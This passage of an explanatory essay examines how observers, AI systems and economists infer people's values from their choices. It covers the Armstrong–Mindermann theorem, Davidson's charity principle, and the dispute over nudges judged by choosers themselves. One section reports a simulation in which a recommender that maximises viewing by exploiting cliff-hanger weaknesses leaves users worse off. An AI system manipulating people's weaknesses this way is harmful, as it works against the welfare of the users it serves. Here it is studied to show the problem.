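| To be healthy | He aims at what he wants, but addiction often defeats him |
| To do exactly what he does, smoking and complaining included | He reasons perfectly |
| To do anything except what he does | He always picks what is worst by his own lights |
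| Nothing | He would act this way whatever he wanted |
| To ruin his health | He aims at the opposite of what he wants, but addiction often defeats him |

Most people would accept only the account in the top row. The hiker's complaints don't rule out the others, because complaining is also behavior, and every planner in the table accounts for it.

The observer can easily construct the perfect reasoner by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the hiker does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then adding a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This produces π. To construct the perfectly perverse man, he changes the sign of every reward and uses a planner that always takes the action with the lowest one, which also produces π.

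Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither a person's choices nor the order in which she ranks things, so that ambiguity is harmless. Another arises when an observer has seen someone in too few situations, but he can reduce it by watching her in more. More watching wouldn't reduce the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer has already seen everything. This ambiguity can also do harm. They cite a proof that whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some possible reward function under which his shortfall is at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

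They compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The comparison is a little loose, since what a woman values is itself a fact about her. But an observer needs a standard of success to call her choice a mistake, and a complete record of her choices does not contain one.

### Why the simplest account doesn't help

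When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't eliminate the theory of the perverse smoker, even though that theory looks contrived. They measure the simplicity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the person can work out π by applying one to the other, which takes only a short instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
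2. Anyone who has π can write down the perfect reasoner with another short instruction: reward whatever π does, and pick the highest reward. The perverse man needs little more than two extra minus signs.
3. So these absurd pairs are within a small, fixed distance of the simplest pair possible.
4. Two minus signs also turn any realistic pair into its opposite. A man who wants health and pursues it in the ordinary human way is therefore about as simple as a man who wants to ruin his health and pursues it backwards.

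Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the realistic pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. If they are right, a strict preference for simplicity would lead the observer away from the truth. Their main reason is that a realistic account of the planner has to specify the strength of every bias, including how it varies from case to case. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle involving gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

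The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the realistic pair took a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. A strict believer in Occam's razor could also use a slight difference in length to choose between two descriptions that are about equally simple, but two extra minus signs would be an odd basis for deciding whether a man wants to be healthy.

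A more promising reply is that an observer could look inside the head. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that some chess computers store a score for each position and choose the moves that they predict will raise it, so an observer who opened up the machine would find its reward function. Armstrong did not dispute this, and said that his own proposed solution used the same idea. But the observer still has to interpret the score. In reply to a different reader, Armstrong described a chess program that holds on to its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overrates bishops because somebody programmed it badly. The stored score could be the same either way. Armstrong allows that an observer might learn more from a brain's wiring than from behaviour, but only with extra assumptions about how to interpret the wiring.

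### The assumptions people rely on

Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra assumptions *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and an observer cannot derive them from observation alone. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share some normative assumptions.

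Many of these assumptions come from ordinary human psychology and seem too obvious to mention. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good state to be in. Other assumptions concern conflicts within one person, such as that her moral values matter more than her tastes, or that she would like to lose her unconscious prejudices and fears. These are more open to dispute, since plenty of people would rather keep a harmless pleasure than live up to every principle they hold.

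Observers also commonly use regret as a guide to what people value. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a toddler who sees a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth repetition, the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. An observer who assumes that people learn from bad results can conclude that the child prefers cupcakes, and can then treat crying as a sign of a poor choice. The method suits food, but a smoker also makes the same choice more reliably over the years, and an observer who applied the assumption mechanically would mistake addiction for learning. The method also needs many repetitions, which decisions such as entering a monastery or asking to come off a ventilator don't provide.

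Observers also rely on what people say they want, which means assuming that people know their own wishes and report them honestly. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't. If the hiker says one thing and does another, the observer has to decide which to trust. A doctor who trusts his words will call the smoking a mistake, while an economist who trusts his choices will say that he wants to smoke and that complaining is easy.

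Gorman and Armstrong use a computer simulation to show how much can depend on that decision. A program recommends one video a day, out of a thousand, to each of 150 simulated users. Every user has five preferences, such as for genre and storyline, and five weaknesses for tricks such as cliff-hangers. A program that knew all ten and tried to keep people watching got them to finish the video about 77 per cent of the time. For a program that chose the video each user would most enjoy, the figure was about 46 per cent. But the first program left users at about −2.4 and the second left them at about +3, on a scale where zero means spending the time on something else.

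Anyone who assumed that people want whatever they watch would have preferred the worse program. But the result depends on Gorman and Armstrong's own decision to list cliff-hangers as a weakness. A viewer who loves suspense might have listed them as a preference, and no one could have told from a record of what she watched whether she or they were right.

### The same problem in economics and machine learning

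Economists face a version of this problem when they try to infer people's welfare from what whole populations buy. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, give the example of a restaurant that serves chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half the diners rank chicken first and steak second, half rank steak first and chicken second, and all of them rank frogs' legs last. An analyst who sees only the totals will find that the diners split evenly between chicken and steak, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. When the menu has only frogs' legs and one other dish, nobody orders frogs' legs.

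But a different group of diners would produce the same totals. Half of them order chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. The other half switch from steak to chicken. No fixed ranking of the dishes fits any of these diners' choices, so economists would call them all irrational. The analyst has to assume that the diners are rational to conclude that half of them are better off with chicken, because without that assumption he can't say which dish is better for anybody.

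The ambiguity has limits. If 51 per cent of the diners rank chicken first and 49 per cent rank steak first, at least 2 per cent must be choosing by a fixed ranking. The analyst could also resolve the ambiguity by watching each diner order from every menu, but that would not help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Even a diner who switches may have a good reason. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who made this kind of diner famous in 1957, supposed that he takes frogs' legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak, so he changes his order without changing his taste in food.

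*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that a person who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists have proposed corrections, such as ignoring choices people make while addicted or badly informed. But the choices themselves don't show what counts as addiction or how much information is enough, so the paper concludes that each correction brings in a value judgment from outside.

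Machine learning researchers in 2025 and 2026 still relied on assumptions, but they were making them explicit. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if an observer knows that a person plans well, he can add to her rewards a bonus for reaching a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it, and no amount of data will show that he is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if she doesn't reason as his model assumes, the method still gives a definite answer, but that answer may not be her own reward. The inferred reward can also include the effects of factors the observer left out, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains in a review of research on how people travel. For example, a woman who takes the bus because she has no car may appear to love buses. *The Limits of Predicting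 Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour also doesn't fully reveal an agent's picture of the world. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that watching people in suitably different environments can yield rewards that carry over to new ones, even if the observer can't determine the rewards completely.

Edelman and colleagues say that AI developers increasingly write values down in ordinary language and rely on a language model to interpret them. Developers then no longer have to infer every value from people's choices, but the model has to make its own assumptions about what the words mean.

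### Davidson on charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued years earlier, in his 1986 essay "Judging Interpersonal Interests", that interpreters must assume that other people's values are largely like their own. A slightly altered version of the essay appears in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

Davidson imagines a woman who is selling a house that two people want, and who wonders which of them wants it more. He thinks she already has a basis for comparing them once she has worked out what each buyer wants, because she can do that only by relating their wishes to her own. On the usual view, by contrast, she first finds out what each buyer wants and then compares the two.

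The argument begins with beliefs. Suppose an interpreter wants to know what a stranger thinks when a dog appears. At first, he can do no better than assume that the dog causes the same belief in the stranger as it does in him. Later he can allow for bad light, poor eyesight, or the stranger not knowing that dogs bark. But if he decided that the stranger was wrong about almost everything to do with dogs, he would have no reason left to think that the stranger's thoughts were about dogs. Philosophers use the term "principle of charity" for the idea that to understand someone, we must take her to be largely right and reasonable by our own standards.

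Davidson extends the principle to desires. A person can both believe that it will rain and want it to rain, so beliefs and desires have the same objects, and an interpreter has to work out both together. The interpreter looks for consistency. If a woman seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, he will suspect that she changed her mind or that he misunderstood the options. He also looks for agreement, because he has to presume that similar things lead them both to similar evaluations. Davidson accepts that other evidence often overrides this presumption, and that people can probably differ more in what they want than in what they believe.

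He thinks an interpreter who abandoned the presumption altogether would no longer be identifying the other person's desires. He does not mean the presumption as advice to be generous or to imagine oneself in another person's position, or as a discovery about human nature.

Charity would rule out most of the table about the smoker. An interpreter who took the hiker to want nothing, or to want the opposite of everything he does, would find nothing they agreed on. Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, but they suppose that a person has a true reward function, which the observer may get wrong. Davidson thinks the observer can be wrong only by missing the best interpretation of everything the person says and does. An interpreter who reads his own standards into that person's mind is therefore not distorting it, and if his interpretation is the best one available,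 it is "as objectively correct as can be".

Observers may take too much comfort in that conclusion. Davidson's theory does not allow the doctor who wants to transfuse the Jehovah's Witness to say that the patient must want to live above all else because any reasonable person does. The doctor and the patient agree about a vast number of things, such as that pain is bad and that people should keep their promises. This shared background lets the doctor understand what the patient means when he refuses blood, and see that they disagree on this one matter. Davidson describes what interpreters have to assume, and experimenters can test whether people assume more than that.

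### Shared values or merely intelligible ones?

The step from beliefs to desires is the weakest part of the argument. A person should believe that a dog is present when one is and not otherwise, so the dog helps the interpreter identify the belief. But she may want a dog most when there is none around, so the interpreter has to find the desire indirectly, by asking what she could want that would make sense of her actions, given her beliefs. This requires her to be fairly coherent and to share many of the interpreter's beliefs about the world, but it is not obvious that she must also share the interpreter's desires.

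R. H. Myers, in *Finding Value in Davidson* (2004), explains why Davidson thought otherwise. Davidson's interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, meanings and desires together, so charity cannot apply to beliefs alone. Myers is sympathetic to the project and has since tried to repair it by starting from people's beliefs about what is worth doing. Charity applies to these as it does to other beliefs, and he argues that people's desires usually respond to them. A critic can answer that a chess player who says it is worth winning fairly may only be expressing a preference for doing so. The interpreter has then learned about another of her desires but has no new reason to share it.

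Agreement may also matter more for some concepts than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) contrasts the words "tree" and "amusing". If members of another society repeatedly seemed wrong about trees, a translator would suspect that their word did not mean "tree". If they laughed at different things from him, he would be much slower to suspect a mistranslation, because he knows that people's sense of humour varies. Values might be like trees or like jokes, though Davidson thought his argument covered all values.

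In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer grants Davidson's whole account of the mind and concludes that it requires agreement only about fairly basic values. The firmest examples are norms of coherence, such as not contradicting oneself and pursuing one's aims in line with one's beliefs. Beyond those, people must share enough to make their differences intelligible, but no particular value is required. Communists, liberals and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, and they can understand one another well enough to know that they disagree about it.

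Lillehammer tests the point with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants a saucer of mud. The wish is baffling on its own, but Lillehammer argues that Davidson's theory allows an interpreter to ascribe it to a person whose other attitudes are coherent and who generally responds to the world as others do. Davidson wrote that people who understand each other can have real differences in their norms. He also denied that ideas of fairness, justice and social welfare have any special role in working out what people want.

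The principle of charity therefore requires much common ground overall, but for any single value it requires only that the observer be able to make sense of it. Marta's tutor has to see how someone with her beliefs about God could want to spend her life in prayer, even if he doesn't think prayer is worth a lifetime. He can see this because he knows what it is to give things up for something he loves. If he insists that she cannot really want the monastery because he would not, he goes beyond what the principle requires.

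Even a charitable interpreter may not reach a single answer. *True Relativism, Interpretation and Our Reasons for Action* takes a case from Davidson's own work in which two rival interpretations of a person's mind are equally adequate, and there is no reason to call either mistaken. This would be a serious problem for an internal standard, because the same choice might be a mistake under one interpretation and sensible under the other.

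### Same choices, different feelings

In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, the philosopher J. R. G. Williams develops a successor to Davidson's theory. He starts from a difficulty that arises even if people are perfectly rational. Bob hates running and most other things, so he runs when his other options are worse. His counterpart, Bob*, loves running and most other things, and he runs when his other options are less enjoyable. Williams stipulates that the two men always make the same choices and that their lives are otherwise as alike as possible. An observer who knew only their choices could not tell which of them was miserable.

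This happens because choices depend only on how options compare. If the observer adds the same amount to the strength of all Bob's desires, his best option stays the same. So Bob's choices can't rule out that he wants everything as keenly as Bob* does.

Williams's theory uses more than choices to interpret a person. The correct interpretation is the one that makes the best sense of her actions given her evidence, which includes seeing her as having good reasons for what she wants. The interpreter should not take her to want a saucer of mud for its own sake if a more reasonable desire fits equally well. The relative strengths he assigns to her desires should also be reasonable. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white bread for tea, but it would be unreasonable for him to prefer it as strongly as he prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death.

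Davidson's interpreter looks for agreement with himself, while Williams's looks for good reasons. Williams's approach is better in theory, because a person can have good reasons that the interpreter has never thought of. In practice, though, the interpreter will rely on his own opinion to judge which reasons are good, so Marta's tutor and her abbess will again give different answers.

The appeal to reasons alone also fails to distinguish Bob from Bob*. They have seen and done the same things, so they seem to have the same reasons, and the theory would then wrongly give them equally strong desires. Williams therefore adds feelings to the evidence. Bob's life is full of displeasure and Bob*'s is full of pleasure, and the correct interpretation has to give each man desires that are reasonable given how he feels. Williams takes this idea from a suggestion by the philosopher Adam Pautz, but he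 rejects a simple version, on which enjoying something automatically gives a person a reason to want it for its own sake.

The addition fits common sense, since anyone who wanted to know how Bob was doing would ask whether he was enjoying himself. But it depends on Williams's assumptions that everyone's feelings fall within the same range of possible pleasures and displeasures, as if everyone saw the same set of colours, and that a rational person's desires match her feelings in some regular way. A nun who finds early prayers miserable but wants them more than anything would test the second assumption. A hedonist might conclude that she doesn't really want them, while the abbess might say that she wants them for a reason unrelated to pleasure.

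### Choosing between assumptions

No observer can infer values from choices without assumptions, and the theorem shows that behaviour cannot supply these assumptions. It does not show that all assumptions are equally good or that an internal standard is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

An observer can prefer assumptions about how people think to assumptions about what they ought to want. People with nearly any set of values can forget things, plan badly when tired and underestimate how long a job will take. An observer can use these facts to explain why Marta missed an application deadline without deciding whether she should have applied. But if he assumes that a gifted student must want to use her gift, he has answered that question before looking at her.

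He can also see whether different assumptions lead to the same conclusion. The hiker says he wants to stop smoking, he regrets having started, and most people in his position want to be healthy. Whether an observer trusts words, regret or ordinary human psychology, he will conclude that the hiker is failing by his own standards. For Mr R., the same three assumptions conflict. He now speaks in favour of dying, though he earlier spoke in favour of living, and ordinary human psychology suggests that people often, though not always, adapt to injuries they once thought unbearable.

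Finally, the observer can ask the chooser which assumptions she accepts. Her answer is also behaviour, so he still has to assume that she means it and has thought about it. But he assumes much less this way than if he decided for her that her moral values outrank her tastes, or that her fears are no part of who she is. Asking also gives her a chance to object, which the hiker did not get before his friend threw the cigarettes into the stream.

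## The dispute in economics over making people "better off, as judged by themselves"

The hiker's friend could have asked him whether he wanted help to quit, but a government that designs pension forms or canteens can't ask millions of people one at a time what help they want. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein nevertheless argued in *Nudge* (2008) that officials could influence people's choices in ways that would "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

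A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or changing prices much. In the book's main example, the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. Something has to go there, so any arrangement she chooses will influence them. Thaler and Sunstein call her a choice architect, and they want her to choose the arrangement that makes her customers best off, as judged by the customers themselves.

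The promise is to correct people's means and leave their ends alone. To do that, the director needs to know her customers' ends, and *Nudge* gives her only a hint. It counts a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is a version of informed preference with willpower added. In *Misbehaving* (2015), Thaler put the aim more simply: "We just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors." The two descriptions do not match, because a person may never call a choice an error even if a flawless version of her would avoid it.

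### Sugden's charge

The economist Robert Sugden based his criticism on that mismatch. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves".

On the wide reading, the phrase refers to what the chooser would prefer if she reasoned perfectly. This reading covers almost any choice, since nobody reasons perfectly, but Sugden thinks it does little to rule out paternalism. He points to a passage in *Nudge* where Thaler and Sunstein list the health risks of obesity and then deny that all or almost all Americans are choosing the best diet for themselves. They don't identify any particular mistake that overweight people make, but infer from the bad result that there must have been one, much as Grill's observer infers that a choice with terrible consequences can't have been voluntary.

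Sugden gives the example of Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years, believing it is sensible, and has no warning signs until he has a heart attack. An expert could say, perhaps rightly, that Bill ignored plenty of evidence. But until the heart attack, Bill would not have called his diet an error, so he did not want anyone to nudge him off it.

The narrow reading of the criterion covers people who already think they are choosing badly. Thaler once put out a bowl of cashew nuts before dinner, saw his guests filling up on them, and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests could have walked into the kitchen for more, so he had only nudged them. They thanked him, which is good evidence that they had wanted to stop. Sugden accepts that the criterion works here but doubts that many choices are like this one.

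To explain why, he imagines a questionnaire for Jane, an overweight customer who knows what dieticians recommend and usually takes the cream cake. Jane might say that she resolves every day to have fruit and can't resist the cake. But she might also say that she loves sweet food and doesn't much want to live to a great age, that she will eat better when she is older, that everyone she knows eats the same way, that her thin grandparents all died young, or that the experts will change their minds in a few years. A psychologist could find a familiar bias behind nearly all of these answers. Jane admits to a failure of her own only in the first, and Sugden guesses, without data, that people seldom give that answer.

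### Sunstein's reply

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) answers that he and Thaler never meant the criterion to rebut the charge of paternalism. They accept the label and use the criterion to "discipline the content of paternalistic interventions". He compares a good nudge to a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination, and the device finds the route using better information about the roads than the driver has.

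He also points out that people often already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Meredith wants to lose a little weight, and calorie labels help her choose lighter dishes. Edna has always meant to join her university's pension plan, and she is glad when the university starts enrolling everyone who doesn't opt out. None of them needs a flawless inner self to know what they want. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, agrees that the criterion raises no problem where people have clear aims and lack only a reminder or a fact. This concession matters because many nudges are text messages and labels.

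They remain further apart on self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden replies that this is a very weak test. The question also began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is a classic nudge. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locks a gambler out for a fixed time, and users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. This figure is no better as evidence than Sunstein's, since many customers bet only now and then, and gamblers in trouble may be the least likely to press the button. Experimenters have since tested more directly whether people disown their choices.

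Sunstein also cites surveys in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia in which strong majorities approved of nudges towards healthy living. Sugden accepts the finding but thinks it doesn't show that people want to be nudged themselves. They may think that nudges are good for others and put up with being nudged too.

Sugden remarks that if a GPS is paternalistic, so are road atlases, car mechanics and chefs, and the word is no longer useful. The comparison has another drawback, which is that a driver tells the GPS where he wants to go, while Jane hasn't told the cafeteria director what she wants, so the director has to guess from the fact that she keeps choosing cake.

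### Mary and her two health plans

Sunstein supplies the hardest case for his own criterion. Mary's health insurance has a default plan, which she gets if she does nothing. The Bronze plan is cheaper than the Gold plan but covers less, so she pays more of each bill. Mary would prefer whichever plan was the default and would have no interest in switching.

| When someone asks Mary | Which plan she prefers |
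|---|---|
| Before she has a plan | Neither |
| After the scheme enrols her in Bronze | Bronze |
| After the scheme enrols her in Gold | Gold |

Suppose the scheme's default is Bronze, and the choice architect is thinking of changing it to Gold. He predicts that Mary, once she has Gold, will judge herself better off than she would have been with Bronze, so the change passes the test. If the default were Gold and he were thinking of changing it to Bronze, that change would pass by the same reasoning. Each default is better than the other, as judged by Mary, so he can't use her judgment to choose between them. Asking her beforehand doesn't help, because at that point she has no preference.

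He could ask what Mary would choose if she understood both plans perfectly. That would give him an answer if one plan were a bad deal for someone with her income and health. But she might understand both plans fully and still have no fixed view on how much she would pay for a given amount of security.

Sunstein admits most of this, but he says the criterion is still useful because it excludes any plan that Mary would dislike even after the scheme enrolled her in it. To choose among the rest, he would study people's welfare directly or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Either method might produce a sensible default. However, anyone measuring Mary's welfare has to decide how to weigh her worries against her money, and other people's choices show what those people want, which is not necessarily what Mary wants.

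Sugden even doubts that people like Mary stay content. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy either way. But Sugden suggests that Thomas, having agreed, might read a medical website shortly before the operation that stresses what he could lose by having it, and wish he had refused. Thomas's judgment changes with the context, so it can't determine which context he ought to judge in. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein need something in Thomas that stays the same however the doctor presents the facts.

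### The flawless reasoner inside each person

Behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from the economists' model of a perfectly rational agent, have often assumed that people have consistent underlying preferences that their mistakes can hide. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine the method based on this assumption, which they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An economist using the method looks for choices that vary with something irrelevant, such as the position of a dish, and treats the variation as a mistake. The economist then works out what the person would have chosen without the mistake and uses that to measure the person's welfare.

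It is hard to say which choice was the mistake. Thaler and two colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked for what sums they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Hardly anyone would say that holding a mug for a few minutes is a good reason to value it twice as highly, so something seems to have gone wrong. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

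In another experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. These choices are also inconsistent, and we can't tell from them whether choosing the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

Infante and colleagues think purifiers overlook this because they picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but inattention, confusion and weak will in the shell keep the person from acting on them. If this picture were right, an economist could work out those preferences by correcting for the shell's effects.

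They test it with a thought experiment. *Nudge* makes fun of the idea that ordinary people have the brain of Einstein, the memory of IBM's Big Blue and the willpower of Gandhi. The experiment compares Joe, an ordinary customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also has all those powers and knows every published fact. The question is whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever the director put it.

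SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. He still has to decide how much pleasure is worth how much health, and calculation may not give him a single answer. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he feels Joe's slight pull towards whatever is in front and can follow it without making an error of logic. So removing Joe's faults has not revealed a hidden preference. If a rational agent must always have a settled ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary ranking in an imaginary being should count as what Joe really wants.

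The argument doesn't apply to every case. Infante and colleagues are willing to call it a mistake when complicated tariffs lead a household to pay more than it needs to for the same electricity, since almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The argument applies where the options differ in several ways that matter, as cake and fruit do, or Bronze and Gold.

They also suggest a more modest use for the economists' methods. Suppose a doctor has to decide for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments contradict one another. She might adjust the answers to fit a workable formula, and then act on it. Infante and colleagues call this *regularising* the data, and they don't object to it as long as the doctor doesn't claim that the adjusted version was in the patient's mind all along.

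### Ranking only what the choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, had already proposed a criterion that does not rely on hidden preferences. They rank option *x* above option *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, however the choice is presented. If the person's choices conflict, they leave the pair unranked.

Suppose that one student in the mug experiment behaves like the typical chooser when she chooses and like the typical seller when she sells. An observer compares the mug with each whole-dollar sum from $1 to $10.

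| Sum of money | When she chooses | When she sells | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $3 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug is better |
| $4 to $7 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | None |
| $8 to $10 | Takes the money | Takes the money | Money is better |

The criterion ranks six of the ten pairs and leaves the other four unranked. It doesn't settle whether she would be better off with the mug or with $5. Nor does it rank Bronze against Gold for Mary, because she picks Bronze under one default and Gold under the other. But suppose the scheme also offered a plan identical to Bronze except that it cost $20 more a month, and Mary never chose it when Bronze was available. Bronze would then rank above it, and Mary's own choices would give the choice architect a reason not to make the more expensive plan the default.

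Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings are never circular, so an official who follows them can't lead someone through a series of "improvements" back to where she began. The criterion also never overrules a choice. If the person picks an option in any of the situations that count, nothing else on the same menu ranks above it. Every other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

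That restraint sometimes gives odd results. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The criterion allows both that she is best off with nothing, as her choice from the thirty suggests, and that she is best off with strawberry but was overwhelmed by the number of flavours.

An economist can rank more options by deciding that some situations don't count, for instance because the person was too confused to take in the options. But the ranking then depends on which situations he excludes. If he excludes the student's sales because fear of loss distorted them, all four unranked pairs favour the money, whereas they all favour the mug if he excludes her other choices because she hadn't yet held it and couldn't appreciate it. Bernheim and Rangel see the same difficulty when someone decides on one thing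 in advance and does another when the time comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while others trust the later one because only then did the person feel what was at stake. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", they write, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about behaviour in general.

Consistent choices are also a problem for the criterion. Bill chose fatty food for years, so the criterion ranks his diet above a healthier one unless someone first excludes his choices as uninformed. Bernheim and Rangel's method has the merit of requiring the economist to state openly which choices he has excluded and why, so critics know what to dispute.

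### Nudges that change what a person values

Mary had no preference until the scheme gave her one. In other cases a person starts with a clear preference and the intervention reverses it. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings puts him off. Afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings pass the test if we go by his new view, but may not if we go by his old one.

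Few people would worry about Jonathan, but they might worry more about a government that nudged people into having children. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience that changes what a person values a "transformative experience", and becoming a parent is the usual example. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the criterion gives no single answer about such experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They think facts about welfare may settle some of these cases, though it is a serious question whether two such different lives can be compared at all.

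Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to repair the test. In one case he uses to show what is wrong with it, a woman has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. The risk would be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and won't wish for another in its place, so she will be glad she didn't wait. Her future gladness is plainly a poor reason to conceive now, and so a poor reason for anyone to nudge her into it.

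Pettigrew shows that requiring the chooser to approve both before and after does not solve the problem either. He imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child, and puts numbers on how much that person values each life they could lead.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

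Suppose someone wants to adopt a child and, after adopting, will still think it better than not adopting. A nudge towards adoption then makes them better off, as judged by themselves, both before and after they adopt. But parenthood will also leave them finding little value in anything, and they would surely do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times. The present self decides for all of them, and should take a weighted average of how much each values the life in question. If the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Not adopting scores 120, because the person's values never change in that life. Since adopting scores lower, the nudge fails, as it should. In general, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the person's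 weighted values favour it both before and after.

In Pettigrew's other, less comfortable example, a person prefers staying childless to being a parent, by 12 to 8, but would come to value life as a parent at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt, although the person now wants the opposite. The future self needs only slightly more than a thirtieth of the total weight for adoption to come out ahead. This result depends almost entirely on the number 128, which assumes that one can measure a future parent's devotion on the same scale as a childless person's present contentment. A tutor who hoped to keep Marta at university could make the same kind of case, since she would have come to love research.

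Officials would also have to know how much weight each person gives her future selves, and many people have never thought about it. This affects even ordinary nudges. Someone who pays £140 a month into a pension might be better off paying £200, but only if she gives her retired self enough weight. If she gives it little weight, an economist may think her irrational. Pettigrew says that if she has heard the arguments and still disagrees, officials should nearly always go by her idea of rationality rather than their own.

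Where people have set no weights, he would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour it. Otherwise the government would be deciding what its citizens care about, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He grants that the knowledge his test requires is hard to get. For the larger decisions in life, the test would in practice permit very few nudges.

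### Doing without the criterion

Some writers think that officials should stop claiming to use each person's own judgment. Hausman recommended purifying preferences in 2012, but his *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) rejects purified preferences as a general standard. He still thinks that officials can correct for false beliefs. In *Hamlet*, for example, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned, and nobody has to examine her inner life to see that she has made a mistake by her own standards.

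Temptation is different. Hausman describes a friend with borderline diabetes who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse, knowing the risks, and regrets it the next morning. Her preference changed overnight, but his own preferences also change when he wants toast one day and cereal the next, and he doesn't call that a mistake. She may feel that her regret reflects what she really wants, but she may also be, as he puts it, a "repressed epicure" who hasn't yet thrown off a strict upbringing. Hausman thinks officials have weak grounds for claiming to know which preference is really hers.

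He would have them rely on rules of thumb about prudent choices, which hold for most people. He admits that a cafeteria director can't know whether displaying healthy food more prominently will benefit any particular customer, but she can know that it will do little harm and probably help many of them. He is still applying an external standard, but he does so openly. When a rule doesn't fit someone, how much that matters depends on how easily she can ignore it. Jane can reach past the fruit, but a new employee who needs all her wages may not notice that she has been enrolled in a pension plan.

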